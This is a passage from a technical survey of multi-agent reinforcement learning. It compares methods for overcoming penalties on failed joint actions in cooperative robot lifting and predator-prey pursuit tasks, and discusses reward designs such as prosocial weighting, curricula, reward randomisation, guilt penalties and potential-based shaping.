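DeReCo's two training stages address a different problem, which is that robots wouldn't know an object's shape, weight and friction in practice. In the first stage, the robots receive this information. In the second, they learn to infer what they need from their own sensors. In simulation, this raised the success rate on unfamiliar objects to 80%, from 68% for the best single-stage method that didn't give the robots this information.

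In tests with physical robots, DeReCo brought two unfamiliar objects to the target position in nine trials out of ten, while the single-stage method never did. Both methods grasped and lifted the object every time, so they differed in how reliably they moved it to the target, not in whether the robots lifted it together.

Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025), in *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, went further and did not let the robots decide when to lift. They trained four-legged robots, each with an arm ending in a flat pad, to press against a box from different sides, raise it and carry it. In the first stage, the box weighed 100 kilograms so that the robots could practise pressing without moving it. In later stages, it weighed at most 2 kilograms, and the robots learned to lift it and then to carry it.

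A separate planner sets where each robot presses and how high it lifts. All the robots receive the same start signal and follow a clock for the first five seconds. They can't communicate with each other, but they don't need to predict whether their partners are about to lift.

When Pandit and colleagues trained the robots with a common signal but without critics that had access to the whole team's observations, the robots failed to synchronise their lifts. With such critics, robots trained only in pairs could work in teams of up to ten. In simulation, teams of two dropped the box or failed to lift it in 5% of episodes, compared with less than 1% for teams of ten.

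The start signal coordinates the robots' decisions to lift, and extra robots share the load. Larger teams would do worse if each robot had to decide independently whether to lift. In physical demonstrations, teams of two, three and four robots also lifted light boxes, though Pandit and colleagues describe a substantial gap between simulation and the real machines.

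## Pursuit experiments

In the standard pursuit task, agents play predators that search a grid for prey, and two of them must act at the same moment to capture it. The team earns a reward if they do and is penalised if one tries alone. The robots that pressed against a box all received the same start signal, so none of them had to decide whether to risk lifting alone. The predators get no such signal, and they also have to find both the prey and a partner. Researchers often use the task to check whether a learning method can overcome relative overgeneralisation.

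### The standard task

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) added the penalty to an older predator-prey game. Two predators hunted one prey on a 5 × 5 grid, or four predators hunted two prey on a 7 × 7 grid. A predator could move in four directions or stop. It caught a prey by standing next to it, without a separate catch action. The team earned 1 if at least two predators caught the same prey at once, and lost 0.5, 1 or 1.5 if only one did.

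Going near the prey was therefore risky in itself. At a penalty of 0.5, teams trained with VDN or QMIX learned to catch prey well, but with four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, they learned to run away from the prey.

In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) made trying to catch prey a separate action. Eight predators hunt eight randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each predator sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. A predator can move in four directions, stay still or, if it is next to a prey, try to catch it. When two predators next to the same prey both choose "catch", the team earns 10, and the prey and both predators leave the grid. The team is penalised for a lone attempt, and Böhmer and colleagues varied this penalty from 0 to 2. The hunt ends when no predators remain or after 200 steps. Eight predators can form only four pairs, so they can catch at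 most four prey, for a maximum return of 40.

### Why inactive teams score 0

At a penalty of 2, teams trained with independent Q-learning, VDN or QMIX all ended with a return of 0. Moving and waiting did not affect the return, so a team that never attempted a capture would score exactly 0. A team could also score 0 by making one capture and five lone attempts, but it is unlikely that all three methods kept producing that balance. Böhmer and colleagues switched exploration off when they measured these returns, so no predator attempted a capture by accident.

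Without a penalty, VDN did as well as any other method. As the penalty grew, more of its training runs failed, and at 1.5 it failed completely.

That is a smaller penalty than the earlier threshold would suggest. Trying to catch the prey is worthwhile up to a shared penalty of 2.5 if two predators stand beside it and choose at random among six actions. But a predator often has no partner beside the prey, so every attempt fails. Partners also soon act less randomly, because Böhmer and colleagues cut the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, or 250 full-length hunts. The limit falls to 1 when half of a partner's actions are random and it otherwise prefers to do something else, because it then tries to catch the prey only one time in twelve. When 5% are random, the limit is below 0.1.

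### QTRAN

VDN and QMIX can't represent that catching is good only if a partner does it too. QTRAN, the method that Son and colleagues proposed, gets around this by training two team values. One is an unrestricted joint value Q, from a network that takes everyone's actions into account. The other is a sum of one value per agent, as in VDN, which lets the agents act separately afterwards. Training then ties the sum to the joint value. For two agents that can see everything, the conditions are

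Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) = Q(a₁, a₂) if a₁ and a₂ are the agents' own highest-valued actions, and

Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) ≥ Q(a₁, a₂) for every other combination.

If agents see only part of the grid, an extra term that doesn't depend on their actions makes up the difference.

The sum may overestimate the value of a joint action but must never underestimate it. The joint action the agents choose has the largest sum, and that sum is accurate. Any other joint action is worth at most its own sum, which is no larger than the chosen action's, so it cannot be worth more than the chosen action.

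Son and colleagues tested this on a small game in which both agents receive the reward shown.

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **You: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **You: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

After training on random actions, QTRAN's individual values added up to 8.00 when both agents chose A and to between 1.9 and 6.1 when only one did, although the true reward for the latter was −12. These errors did not change the agents' choice, because the sums were still below 8. VDN and QMIX both led the agents to a combination worth 0. In 310 further games with random rewards, QTRAN always found the best joint action, while VDN and QMIX both did so in only 114.

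An unrestricted value takes a lot of experience to learn because eight predators with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions. Even with four predators, basic QTRAN never reached a positive reward in 10 million training steps at a penalty of 1.5. A modified version, which keeps the sum closer to the true values of bad joint actions, was still improving when training ended. Böhmer and colleagues found that basic QTRAN could learn the eight-predator task at a penalty of 2, but needed many more samples than their own method. According to Amato, newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

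### Weighted QMIX

QMIX can't represent every joint value accurately. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) kept this restriction but changed which errors count most in training. QMIX normally weights an error by how often the joint action occurs, and successful captures are rare. Weighted QMIX multiplies the errors on less promising joint actions by a factor α below 1, so the value of a capture has more influence on the fit.

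The method has two versions, which differ in what they count as promising. Centrally-Weighted QMIX gives full weight to the joint action that the agents currently prefer and to any result that beats it. Optimistically-Weighted QMIX gives full weight to any joint action whose current estimated value is too low. Both also train a separate, unrestricted network to estimate the value of joint actions, because the restricted values become less reliable for joint actions with a low weight.

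Rashid and colleagues use Son and colleagues' small game to explain why the weighting is needed, but they misidentify QMIX's best fit. They state that it gives every combination involving A a value of −12, so the agents avoid A. That fit has a total squared error of 400. A fit with 8 for the best combination and −6 for everything else also satisfies QMIX's restriction, has an error of 288, and leads both agents to choose A. QMIX's failure in Son and colleagues' test must therefore be partly due to how training proceeds.

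The argument would hold if each −12 penalty were −16. The best unweighted fit would then lead the agents to avoid A, and multiplying the errors on all the other combinations by 0.1 would make them choose A again.

In the eight-predator task with a penalty of 2, both versions of Weighted QMIX succeeded and learned faster than QTRAN. QMIX failed, as did MADDPG and MASAC, two methods that train separate policies with a central critic. The predators also failed to solve the task when Weighted QMIX was run without either its weighting or its unrestricted network.

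Rashid and colleagues also prove that an idealised version always finds the best joint action if α is small enough. Their proof needs an α below 1 divided by the number of joint actions, which here means less than one in 1.7 million. The experiments used 0.1, so the proof doesn't explain why the method succeeded in them. A very small α is also impractical, since performance in the video game StarCraft fell considerably when α was too low.

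The extra components can also reduce performance. On one difficult StarCraft map, Weighted QMIX did worse than ordinary QMIX with more exploration, and it improved only after Rashid and colleagues redesigned the unrestricted network.

### Coordination graphs

Böhmer and colleagues' own method, DCG, learns values for pairs of predators as well as for individuals. A coordination graph specifies which pairs get a value. If fᵢ is the value for one agent and fᵢⱼ the value for a pair, the team value is

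Q = average of fᵢ(aᵢ) + average of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ).

A pair value can be high when both predators try to catch a prey and low when only one does, which suits a task where a capture needs exactly two predators. But pair values did badly in the six-agent penalty game described earlier, where all the agents had to agree. Böhmer and colleagues note that DCG could use values for larger groups, but would then need more samples.

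The predators choose their actions by exchanging several rounds of messages. In each message, a predator tells a neighbour in the graph how well it expects to do for each action the neighbour might take. With eight predators and all 28 pairs in the graph, a round takes a few thousand calculations, whereas checking every joint action would require comparing 1.7 million values. The procedure is certain to settle only if the graph has no loops. A graph of all 28 pairs has many loops, but the procedure worked well in practice.

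At a penalty of 2, every training run with all 28 pairs solved the task. Learning was much slower with separate parameters for each pair than with one shared network, because sharing let each pair's experience train the values for all the others.

Leaving pairs out made the method unreliable. Böhmer and colleagues arranged the predators in a line, a ring or a star, which keeps only seven or eight of the 28 pairs. Some runs came close to the best return and others scored 0. The researchers suggest that in the failed runs, the early captures were made by unconnected predators, which had no shared value and so could not learn that catching together was good, and that these predators stopped trying before a connected pair had succeeded.

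#### Learning which agents to coordinate with

In DCG, someone has to choose the graph in advance. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces DICG, in which the agents learn the graph. One network uses the agents' observations to assign a strength to the connection between each pair of agents, and a second network uses these strengths to combine the agents' information. DICG passes the combined information to a policy-gradient learner, either while the agents act or only to the critic during training. Unlike DCG, it doesn't calculate a value for each pair of actions.

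Li and colleagues tested DICG on a similar hunt with eight predators, but their prey tried to escape and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. If this is deducted once per step for the whole team, doing nothing for 200 steps scores −20, so a score of 0 no longer indicates inactivity. As the penalty for lone attempts increased, only DICG learned quickly and reliably. Agents that learned from their own observations improved slowly and levelled off at a lower return. A policy that received all the agents' observations combined earned a positive return only when lone attempts were not penalised, so more information alone was not enough.

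Under larger penalties, predators also gave more weight to distant teammates in their learned connections, which is consistent with looking for a partner before approaching the prey.

### QPLEX and the exploration schedule

QPLEX can represent joint values that QMIX can't, while letting agents act separately. It splits the team value into the value of the situation and a second term that is never positive. This term is 0 when every agent takes its preferred action, and can be any negative number otherwise. For example, if both predators prefer to catch the prey, the term can be a large negative number when only one of them tries.

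QPLEX failed in Rashid and colleagues' test at a penalty of 2. They took this as a sign that a method can struggle to learn a value even when it can represent it.

*QPLEX* (2020) reports the opposite result on the same task. Both QPLEX and QMIX solved it when the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over 1 million steps instead of the usual 50,000, though QMIX needed more samples. Rashid and colleagues followed a standard setup with the shorter schedule, and this difference probably explains the disagreement. When its partners explore for longer, each predator has more chances to take part in a capture before it learns not to try.

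QMIX's success also means that its restriction can't be the only reason it fails in this task. But the longer exploration schedule takes 5,000 full-length hunts, compared with 250, and it isn't a general remedy, since Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX performed poorly with that much exploration in StarCraft.

Later comparisons on the same kind of hunt had mixed results. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that QPLEX and QMIX did clearly worse at a penalty of 2. *ReMIX* (2023) tested four versions of the task and found that QMIX and two policy-based methods, FOP and DOP, mostly settled on limited cooperation.

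### UneVEn

UneVEn, the multi-task method of Gupta and colleagues, makes partners more likely to cooperate while they explore, whereas longer exploration gives agents more random experience.

A small change in a partner's behaviour can greatly lower the penalty at which trying to catch the prey is still worthwhile. In Gupta and colleagues' simplified hunt, a partner choosing at random tries to catch the prey a third of the time, and trying is worthwhile if the penalty is smaller than the reward. If the partner has begun to favour moving away and tries only a fifth of the time, the penalty must be less than a third of the reward.

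Now suppose that the partner spends a quarter of its time repeating what it learned in an easier task, where it always tries to catch the prey, and otherwise acts at random. It then tries with probability

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2,

and no shared penalty, however large, makes trying the worse choice. The method does need some related tasks that are easy enough to solve first. If the predators learn to avoid the prey in all of them, they have no cooperative behaviour to repeat.

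### Results by penalty

The table combines the results for Son and colleagues' four-predator game and Böhmer and colleagues' eight-predator task. A dash means that none of the results above applies to that combination.

| Method | 4 predators, penalty 0.5 | 4 predators, penalty 1 | 4 predators, penalty 1.5 | 8 predators, no penalty | 8 predators, penalty 1.5 | 8 predators, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
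| Independent Q-learning | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |
| VDN | Learns | Flees | Flees | Learns | Fails | Fails |
| QMIX | Learns | Flees | Flees | – | – | Fails, but learns with long exploration |
| QTRAN | Learns | Learns | Basic version fails, modified version improves slowly | – | – | Learns slowly |
| Weighted QMIX | – | – | – | – | – | Learns |
| QPLEX | – | – | – | – | – | Fails, but learns with long exploration |
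| DCG, all pairs | – | – | – | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| DCG, line, ring or star | – | – | – | – | – | Some runs fail |

The penalties in the two tasks aren't comparable. A capture is worth 1 with four predators and 10 with eight, so a penalty of 1.5 in the smaller game is one and a half times the reward, while a penalty of 2 in the larger game is only a fifth of it. But two predators in the smaller game only have to be next to the prey at the same time, whereas in the larger game they must also choose the same special action at the same moment.

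Unlike the other methods in the table, DCG also lets predators exchange messages while they hunt, so they can agree to attempt a capture before either takes the risk. Predators trained with QTRAN or Weighted QMIX have to decide separately. DCG's success is good evidence for using pair values when agents can communicate, but it doesn't show how well agents would do without messages.

### What the task leaves out

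The eight-predator task tests almost nothing except whether the penalty for failed attempts deters predators from trying to capture prey. Predators have no incentive to free-ride, because holding back saves no effort and the team can reach the maximum of 40 only if all eight take part in a capture. Two predators are always enough for a capture, and the penalty always falls on the whole team. A method that succeeds here might still fail if a capture needed four predators, or if a predator that tried alone bore the whole penalty.

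Böhmer and colleagues also compared DCG with VDN on six StarCraft maps and found little difference on almost all of them. They concluded that these battles probably don't cause relative overgeneralisation. Good results in StarCraft are therefore weak evidence that a method can cope with a penalty for lone attempts.

### Hares and unfamiliar teammates

In the standard task, the predators have all trained together and earn nothing for the alternative to a joint capture. McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, changed both features. Their grid contains stags, which need two hunters, and hares, which one hunter can catch for a smaller reward. The team is penalised if a hunter tries for a stag without enough help. A hunter that makes a capture is out for the rest of the episode, so one that takes a hare gives up its chance of a stag.

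Only some of the hunters learn. The others follow fixed policies, and their number and behaviour change between episodes. The learners don't have access to these teammates' observations or actions when choosing their own actions. McAlinden and colleagues tested whether giving this information to the critic during training helps.

The critic predicts the reward, and an action gets credit for doing better than the prediction. If a learner tries for a stag beside a teammate that always hunts hares, a critic given the teammate's behaviour will predict a low reward, so the failure counts less heavily against trying for stags in general.

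McAlinden and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which six agents earn 1 if they all choose the same number, 0 or 1. Two of them learn, and the other four mostly choose 0 in some episodes and mostly 1 in others. Giving the critic information about the teammates' behaviour cuts the variance of the credit for choosing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124 if the learners choose 0 in 80% of rounds, but raises it to 0.281 if they choose 0 in only 20%. The extra information helps most with actions that the learners already take often, so it could be less useful to a team that has almost stopped trying for stags.

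In the stag hunt, the better-informed critic sped up learning with both of the training methods that McAlinden and colleagues tried. It also raised average returns with all four types of teammate in the final tests. With MAT, one of the two methods, the gains ranged from 0.20 to 0.50, and the three largest were statistically significant. These returns add up stags, hares and penalties, so an improvement could come from catching more stags or from making fewer failed attempts.

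### Central control when the prey learn

Prey in the standard task move at random, but real prey adapt to their hunters. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) had two predators and two prey learn at the same time on an 8 × 8 grid. The experiment tests a common assumption behind the methods above, that training agents centrally makes them cooperate better. It doesn't test whether penalties discourage predators from attempting a capture alone, because one predator could catch a prey by itself and attempts carried no penalty.

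Each side used either independent Q-learning or a central learner with one value for every joint action. All the learners saw the whole grid and stored their values in tables, so differences in information or in neural networks can't explain the results. The results table shows the average number of steps the predators took to catch both prey, up to a limit of 200.

| Predators | Prey | Equal speeds | Faster predators | Faster prey |
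|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 24.9 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| Central | Independent | 54.4 | 30.1 | 61.5 |
| Independent | Central | 113.2 | 71.4 | 96.4 |
| Central | Central | 48.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |

Central learning had no consistent advantage. Independent predators caught independent prey much faster than central predators did, but central predators were much faster when the prey also learned centrally. Atif and colleagues emphasise that hunts were shorter when both sides learned independently than when both learned centrally. But that comparison changes the prey as well as the predators, so it can't show that independent learning is better for predators in general.

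The central learner might also do badly if the task penalised lone attempts, because its agents choose actions by averaging over what a partner might do, much as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners did.

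## Changing the rewards

Most methods tested on pursuit tasks leave the penalty unchanged and change how the predators learn. A designer can instead keep an ordinary learning method and change the payoffs.

### The payoff for a lone attempt

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient learners on a stag hunt in which hunting together gave each agent a reward of 2 and foraging always gave 1. They varied g, the payoff for hunting alone. The critical probability p* in this game is (1 − g)/(2 − g), which rises from 1/2 when g is 0 to 4/5 when g is −3. As g fell, the learners became less likely to end up hunting together, although the payoffs at both equilibria stayed the same.

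Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested much larger losses in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. In their game, hunting together earns each agent a reward of 4, while foraging earns 3 beside a lone hunter and 1 beside another forager. They proved an upper limit on the chance that policy gradient finds the good outcome from a random start. The limit equals 1 − (p*)², the chance that at least one agent starts by hunting more often than p*.

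| Payoff for hunting alone | p* | Chance of joint hunting is at most |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% |
| −50 | 98% | 4% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% |

In practice, agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, rarely found the good outcome, and they found it less often as the loss grew. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes a similar effect in a game where only the agents with the strongest signals should act. Adding a penalty for coordination failures sharply lowered the success of every existing method in the comparison.

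The obvious response is to shrink the penalty. In the box task with a reward of 1 and a private penalty of 3, cutting the penalty to 0.1 lowers p* from 75% to 9%. But if the original penalty reflected real damage, such as a dropped box, the robot will learn to lift with a partner that helps only half the time, losing an average of 1 per attempt when the damage is counted.

### Valuing the partner's reward

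A designer can instead keep the penalty and make an agent prosocial, which means that it also values its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a prosocial agent the reward

(1 − α) × (own reward) + α × (partner's reward).

A selfish agent has an α of 0, and an agent with an α of 1/2 gives both rewards equal weight.

They proved that in any two-player stag hunt, raising either agent's α makes joint hunting reachable from more starting points. With J for the joint payoff, L for the lone payoff, and S₁ and S₀ for the payoffs from abstaining when the partner does and doesn't make the attempt, the threshold becomes

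p* = [(S₀ − L) − α(S₁ − L)] / [(J − S₁) + (S₀ − L)].

The threshold falls for two reasons. A prosocial agent that hunts alone gives some weight to its partner's safe payoff, so the failed hunt lowers its reward by less. If it abstains while its partner hunts, its reward includes part of its partner's loss.

In the box task, an α of 1/2 cuts p* from 3/4 to 3/8. Suppose the partner lifts half the time. The prosocial robot then scores (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 for lifting and −1.5/2 = −0.75 for staying still, so it lifts. Because it lifts reliably, its selfish partner does best by lifting too. The prosocial robot may lose some reward at first, but it later earns 1 per lift, whereas two selfish robots might have earned nothing.

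This doesn't work from every starting point. Each robot starts with an estimate of how often its partner lifts. If each robot's estimate is above its own threshold, both learn to lift, and if each is below, both learn to stay still. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how quickly each robot learns.

| | Both above p* | Both below p* | One above, one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish robots | 6% | 56% | 38% |
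| One prosocial robot | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Two prosocial robots | 39% | 14% | 47% |

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's two-player experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though neither arrangement guaranteed success.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem also covers agents so prosocial that they hunt no matter what their partner does. In the box task this requires an α of 1, which makes the robot ignore its own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer used an α of 1/2 in their experiments, because an agent with a higher α may give up more of its own reward than its partner gains.

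Prosociality can't add anything if the agents already receive the same reward, as in the lifting tasks that Liu and colleagues designed.

### When one prosocial agent is not enough

With more than two agents, the effect of a single prosocial agent depends on who interacts with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play stag hunts on a network, each choosing one action for all its neighbours. In a star, where four agents each played only with the fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances. When everyone played with everyone, one prosocial agent had little influence. If p* is 3/4 and one of an agent's four neighbours always hunts, the other three must each hunt more than two-thirds of the time to make hunting worthwhile.

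The weakest-link game was harder still. Five players each chose an effort from 0 to 5, and each received a multiple of the lowest effort minus their own. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high. With a multiple of 2, a selfish player expects to gain from raising its effort by one unit only if the chance that all four others will do the same is above 50%. For a player that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group's average, raising effort is worthwhile above 30%. But that still requires each of the others to be 74% likely to raise their effort, down from 84%.

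Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested longer games on a five-by-five grid. In one, a stag chased the nearer agent and hurt any agent that met it alone. In another, Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured and picking it gave both agents 2. Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest, because untrained agents often stumbled on mature plants and learned that waiting earned more. It helped little in the stag game, because the agent being chased usually met the stag without its partner, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away.

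Two further games rewarded agents for keeping up a streak, either by stepping onto lit squares together or by returning the ball in a version of the Atari game Pong. Each success gave both agents a reward of 1, but if one agent broke the streak, the other received a penalty that grew with the streak's length. Prosocial agents kept up longer streaks in both games, even though they had to learn Pong from the screen image.

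### Side effects of sharing rewards

A partner may fail to respond to a prosocial agent. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built agents that estimate their partner's reward, without seeing it, from their own value function with the two players' roles reversed. In one stag hunt, the reward was 4 for hunting together, −1 for hunting alone and 3 for foraging beside a lone hunter. Pairs of these agents learned to hunt together, while pairs of PPO learners settled on foraging.

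In the stag hunt, an always-cooperative agent averaged a reward of 2.9 when playing with a PPO learner, which averaged 3.8. Both figures are consistent with the learner foraging about 22% of the time. Foraging also lowered the learner's own reward, because it could have earned 4 by hunting. In a prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator does increase a player's reward, the averages were 0.7 and 3.7. Morri and colleagues then let the agent turn hostile for a few rounds whenever its partner's behaviour fell short. In the stag hunt, this raised the pair's combined reward to almost exactly the maximum of 8.

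QMIX, trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, also missed the best outcome, even though that sum averages 5 when an agent hunts beside a random partner and only 3 when it forages. Sharing the reward had already removed the usual reason for avoiding the hunt, so the failure must have another cause.

Sharing rewards can also create lazy agents. Tang and colleagues found an extreme case in Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In one version, an agent was rewarded for mass it ate but not penalised for mass it lost. When two agents shared their rewards, the smaller one rarely hunted. It waited in a corner for its partner to eat it, which raised the team's reward.

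A team can learn to work together even when its members share a reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents on one collective reward, and the teams' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

But in a separate test, the agents became less willing to take risks together over the same training. Eight agents played three rounds of a stag hunt in which six had to hunt for the hunt to succeed. The share choosing stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end, when groups succeeded in about half the rounds. More agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their reasoning, while openly self-interested reasoning became no more common. Their caution was understandable, because if each of the other seven hunts 56% of the time, independently, the chance that at least five will hunt is only 34%.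 Zarov and colleagues compared different stages of one training run, so something other than the shared reward could have caused the decline.

### Starting without the penalty

A designer can remove the penalty only at the start of training, so that agents don't learn to be reckless. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) does this in three steps.

1. They train the team with a small penalty, or none, until it stops improving.
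2. They carry over what the team has learned to the real task and continue training with the full penalty.
3. If the team still fails, they repeat the process with a larger penalty in the first step.

By the time the full penalty applies, each agent's partners usually join in, so even a large shared penalty is unlikely to deter the agent. Shi and colleagues also let random exploration keep declining across the stages. Resetting it to its initial level would have made the agents' partners unreliable just as the penalty for failure increased.

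With QMIX, Shi and colleagues carry over both the value function and the stored experiences that the agents learn from. These experiences include many successful captures, which stop a run of early failures from quickly changing the values. Without the stored experiences, teams did worse in both hunts tested and were less consistent in StarCraft. One drawback is that stored failures keep their old rewards, so the agents continue to learn that some failures carry no penalty until new experiences replace the old ones.

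The first hunt in the results table is Böhmer and colleagues' eight-predator task, and the second uses the same reward and penalty. In StarCraft, losing units reduced the team's reward.

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX | QMIX with CURO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 predators, two needed | Fails | Fails | Solves | Solves |
| 16 predators, three needed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Solves |
| StarCraft maps solved, out of four | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

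In all these tasks, one stage without a penalty was enough, so the penalty rose to its full size in a single step.

CURO also helped the policy-gradient methods HATRPO and HAPPO. Shi and colleagues used simulated robots whose joints were controlled by separate agents, and multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. HATRPO improved on all four robots and HAPPO on most of them. Only one combination of robot and method needed an intermediate step, raising the multiplier from 1 to 30 and then to 100.

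Shi and colleagues also compared StarCraft teams trained up to the full penalty with ordinary QMIX teams trained without one. The teams trained with the penalty still won nearly every battle, and they lost fewer units or, on the map where few units died, took less damage. This is direct evidence that leaving out a penalty for real losses can make agents reckless. The two groups also differed in their training stages, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

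CURO works only if the reward contains a separate penalty that the designer can reduce. Its first stage can also be hard to learn if agents need the penalty to distinguish a failed attempt from doing nothing, as *GridToPix* found with furniture moving.

### Training on many versions of the payoffs

Tang and colleagues vary all the important payoffs instead of choosing one to reduce. They draw several sets of payoffs at random and train a separate team on each. They then test every team on the real payoffs and train the best team further on the real task.

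If each of the four payoffs in a two-player stag hunt is drawn at random from −1 to 1, then in a quarter of draws hunting is better whatever the partner does. In another quarter, the game is still a stag hunt or its mirror image, and agents that start at random end up hunting together half the time. Each draw therefore has a 3/8 chance of producing a team that hunts together, and ten draws have a 99% chance of producing at least one. Tang and colleagues give a chance of at least 0.4 per draw, but their proof also counts some games in which the two agents would learn to choose different actions. The size of the real penalty doesn't affect these chances. When the real payoffs return, neither agent in a team that hunts together gains by stopping.

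Tang and colleagues tested random payoffs in Monster-Hunt, a version of Peysakhovich and Lerer's stag game. Each agent earned 5 when they caught the monster together, lost 2 for meeting it alone and earned 2 for eating an apple. One useful set of random payoffs kept the 5, gave nothing for apples and gave agents 2 for meeting the monster alone. Agents trained on this set usually went to the same square and waited for the monster. After further training on the real payoffs, they met up and then approached the monster together. They earned more than agents trained with any of six alternatives, including a shared reward and several methods designed to improve exploration.

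In the standard version of Agar.io, the method achieved an average reward of 4.3, compared with 3.8 from training the same number of teams on the real payoffs. In the version where losing mass carried no penalty, it raised the average from 3.3 to 8.9. Some of that larger gain came from agents exploiting a loophole in the real rewards by letting each other eat parts of their cells.

Random payoffs can teach harmful behaviour, such as approaching the monster alone. In a simulator, the designer can discard teams that do badly on the real task, but physical robots would do damage before the designer could reject them. The method also needs many training runs, and the designer has to know which events' payoffs to vary.

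### Penalising abstention and guilt

Another option is to penalise inaction, so that a robot beside the box loses D whenever it stays still. With a reward of 1 and a private penalty of 3, lifting is then better if the partner's chance of lifting exceeds (3 − D)/4. Setting D to 1 lowers this threshold from 75% to 50%. But if D is above 3, the robot does better by lifting even when it has no partner, so it learns to attempt lifts that can't succeed.

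A guilt penalty is more selective, because it applies only when an agent lets its partner down. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, subtract

θ × max(0, E − partner's reward),

where E is the reward that the agent believes its partner expects, and θ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one of their games, hunting together pays 40 and hunting alone pays 0. Foraging pays 30 beside a lone hunter and 20 beside another forager. An agent is penalised θ for each point by which its partner's payoff falls short of what the agent believes the partner expects. Suppose each agent believes that its partner expects 25. If both forage, each partner falls 5 short, so each agent scores 20 − 5θ. When θ is above 4, this score is below the 0 from hunting alone, and joint hunting is the only equilibrium in which neither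 agent randomises. But if each agent believes that its partner expects 20 or less, neither is penalised when both forage, and mutual foraging remains an equilibrium.

More generally, the guilt penalty removes the safe equilibrium only if E exceeds S₀ and

θ > (S₀ − L) / (min(E, S₁) − S₀).

This can't happen in the box task, because a robot that stays still gets 0 whether or not its partner lifts. Guilt can still help there by penalising a robot that leaves its partner to lift alone. With θ = 1 and an expected reward of 0, p* falls from 3/4 to 3/7.

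A strong guilt penalty can also produce pointless attempts. Nguyen and colleagues set θ at 200 in one experiment. Suppose an agent always hunts, and its partner always forages and has come to expect 30. The agent would then score 20 − (200 × 10) = −1,980 for foraging, so it would keep hunting alone for 0 instead of earning 20.

In grid versions of the stag hunt, selfish agents failed to learn to cooperate even when they started near the stag, while agents with a guilt penalty learned to cooperate whether they started near the stag or the hares. Agents that started near the hares learned faster if they updated their estimate of what their partner believed about them. Nguyen and colleagues counted an agent that hunted stag alone as cooperative, so some of the cooperation they reported may have been futile solo hunts.

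A guilt penalty can make agents more cautious if it follows risky choices. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) had two agents take turns choosing between a safe payment and a lottery for both of them. An agent incurred the penalty if it chose the lottery and its partner did badly. As the weight on guilt rose from 0 to 1.118, the share of safe choices rose from 10% to 46%, and the pair's total return fell from 22.7 to 18.4. The return may include the guilt penalties, and Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. But the result suggests that guilt about failed lifts could discourage lifting, while guilt about abandoning a partner would encourage it.

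Agents can also punish one another. According to *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), simply giving independent learners an action that punishes others often fails to produce cooperation. But when Zarov and colleagues trained language-model agents in a game where each could contribute to a common pool, contributions fell sharply without a punishment stage and stayed at 94–97% with one. Both results come from games where agents can gain by free-riding, so they provide little evidence about agents that hold back to avoid acting alone.

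### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

A designer may want to guide robots towards the box without changing what they should do there. A simple bonus of 0.9 for every arrival would teach a robot to step away and come back repeatedly. Potential-based shaping avoids this by taking the bonus back later. The designer gives each situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

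to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose Φ is 1 beside the box and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. A robot that reaches the box gains 0.9. If the robot walks away or the episode ends on the next step, it loses 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the total is zero.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved that a bonus of this form leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged if Φ is 0 when the task ends. It also proved that any other bonus based on the move from s to s′ may change the equilibria in some task. The learner and the bonus have to use the same γ, though *SAT-MARL* (2020) found that a mismatch made almost no practical difference in its tests. *MARS-RA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that Φ can change during training.

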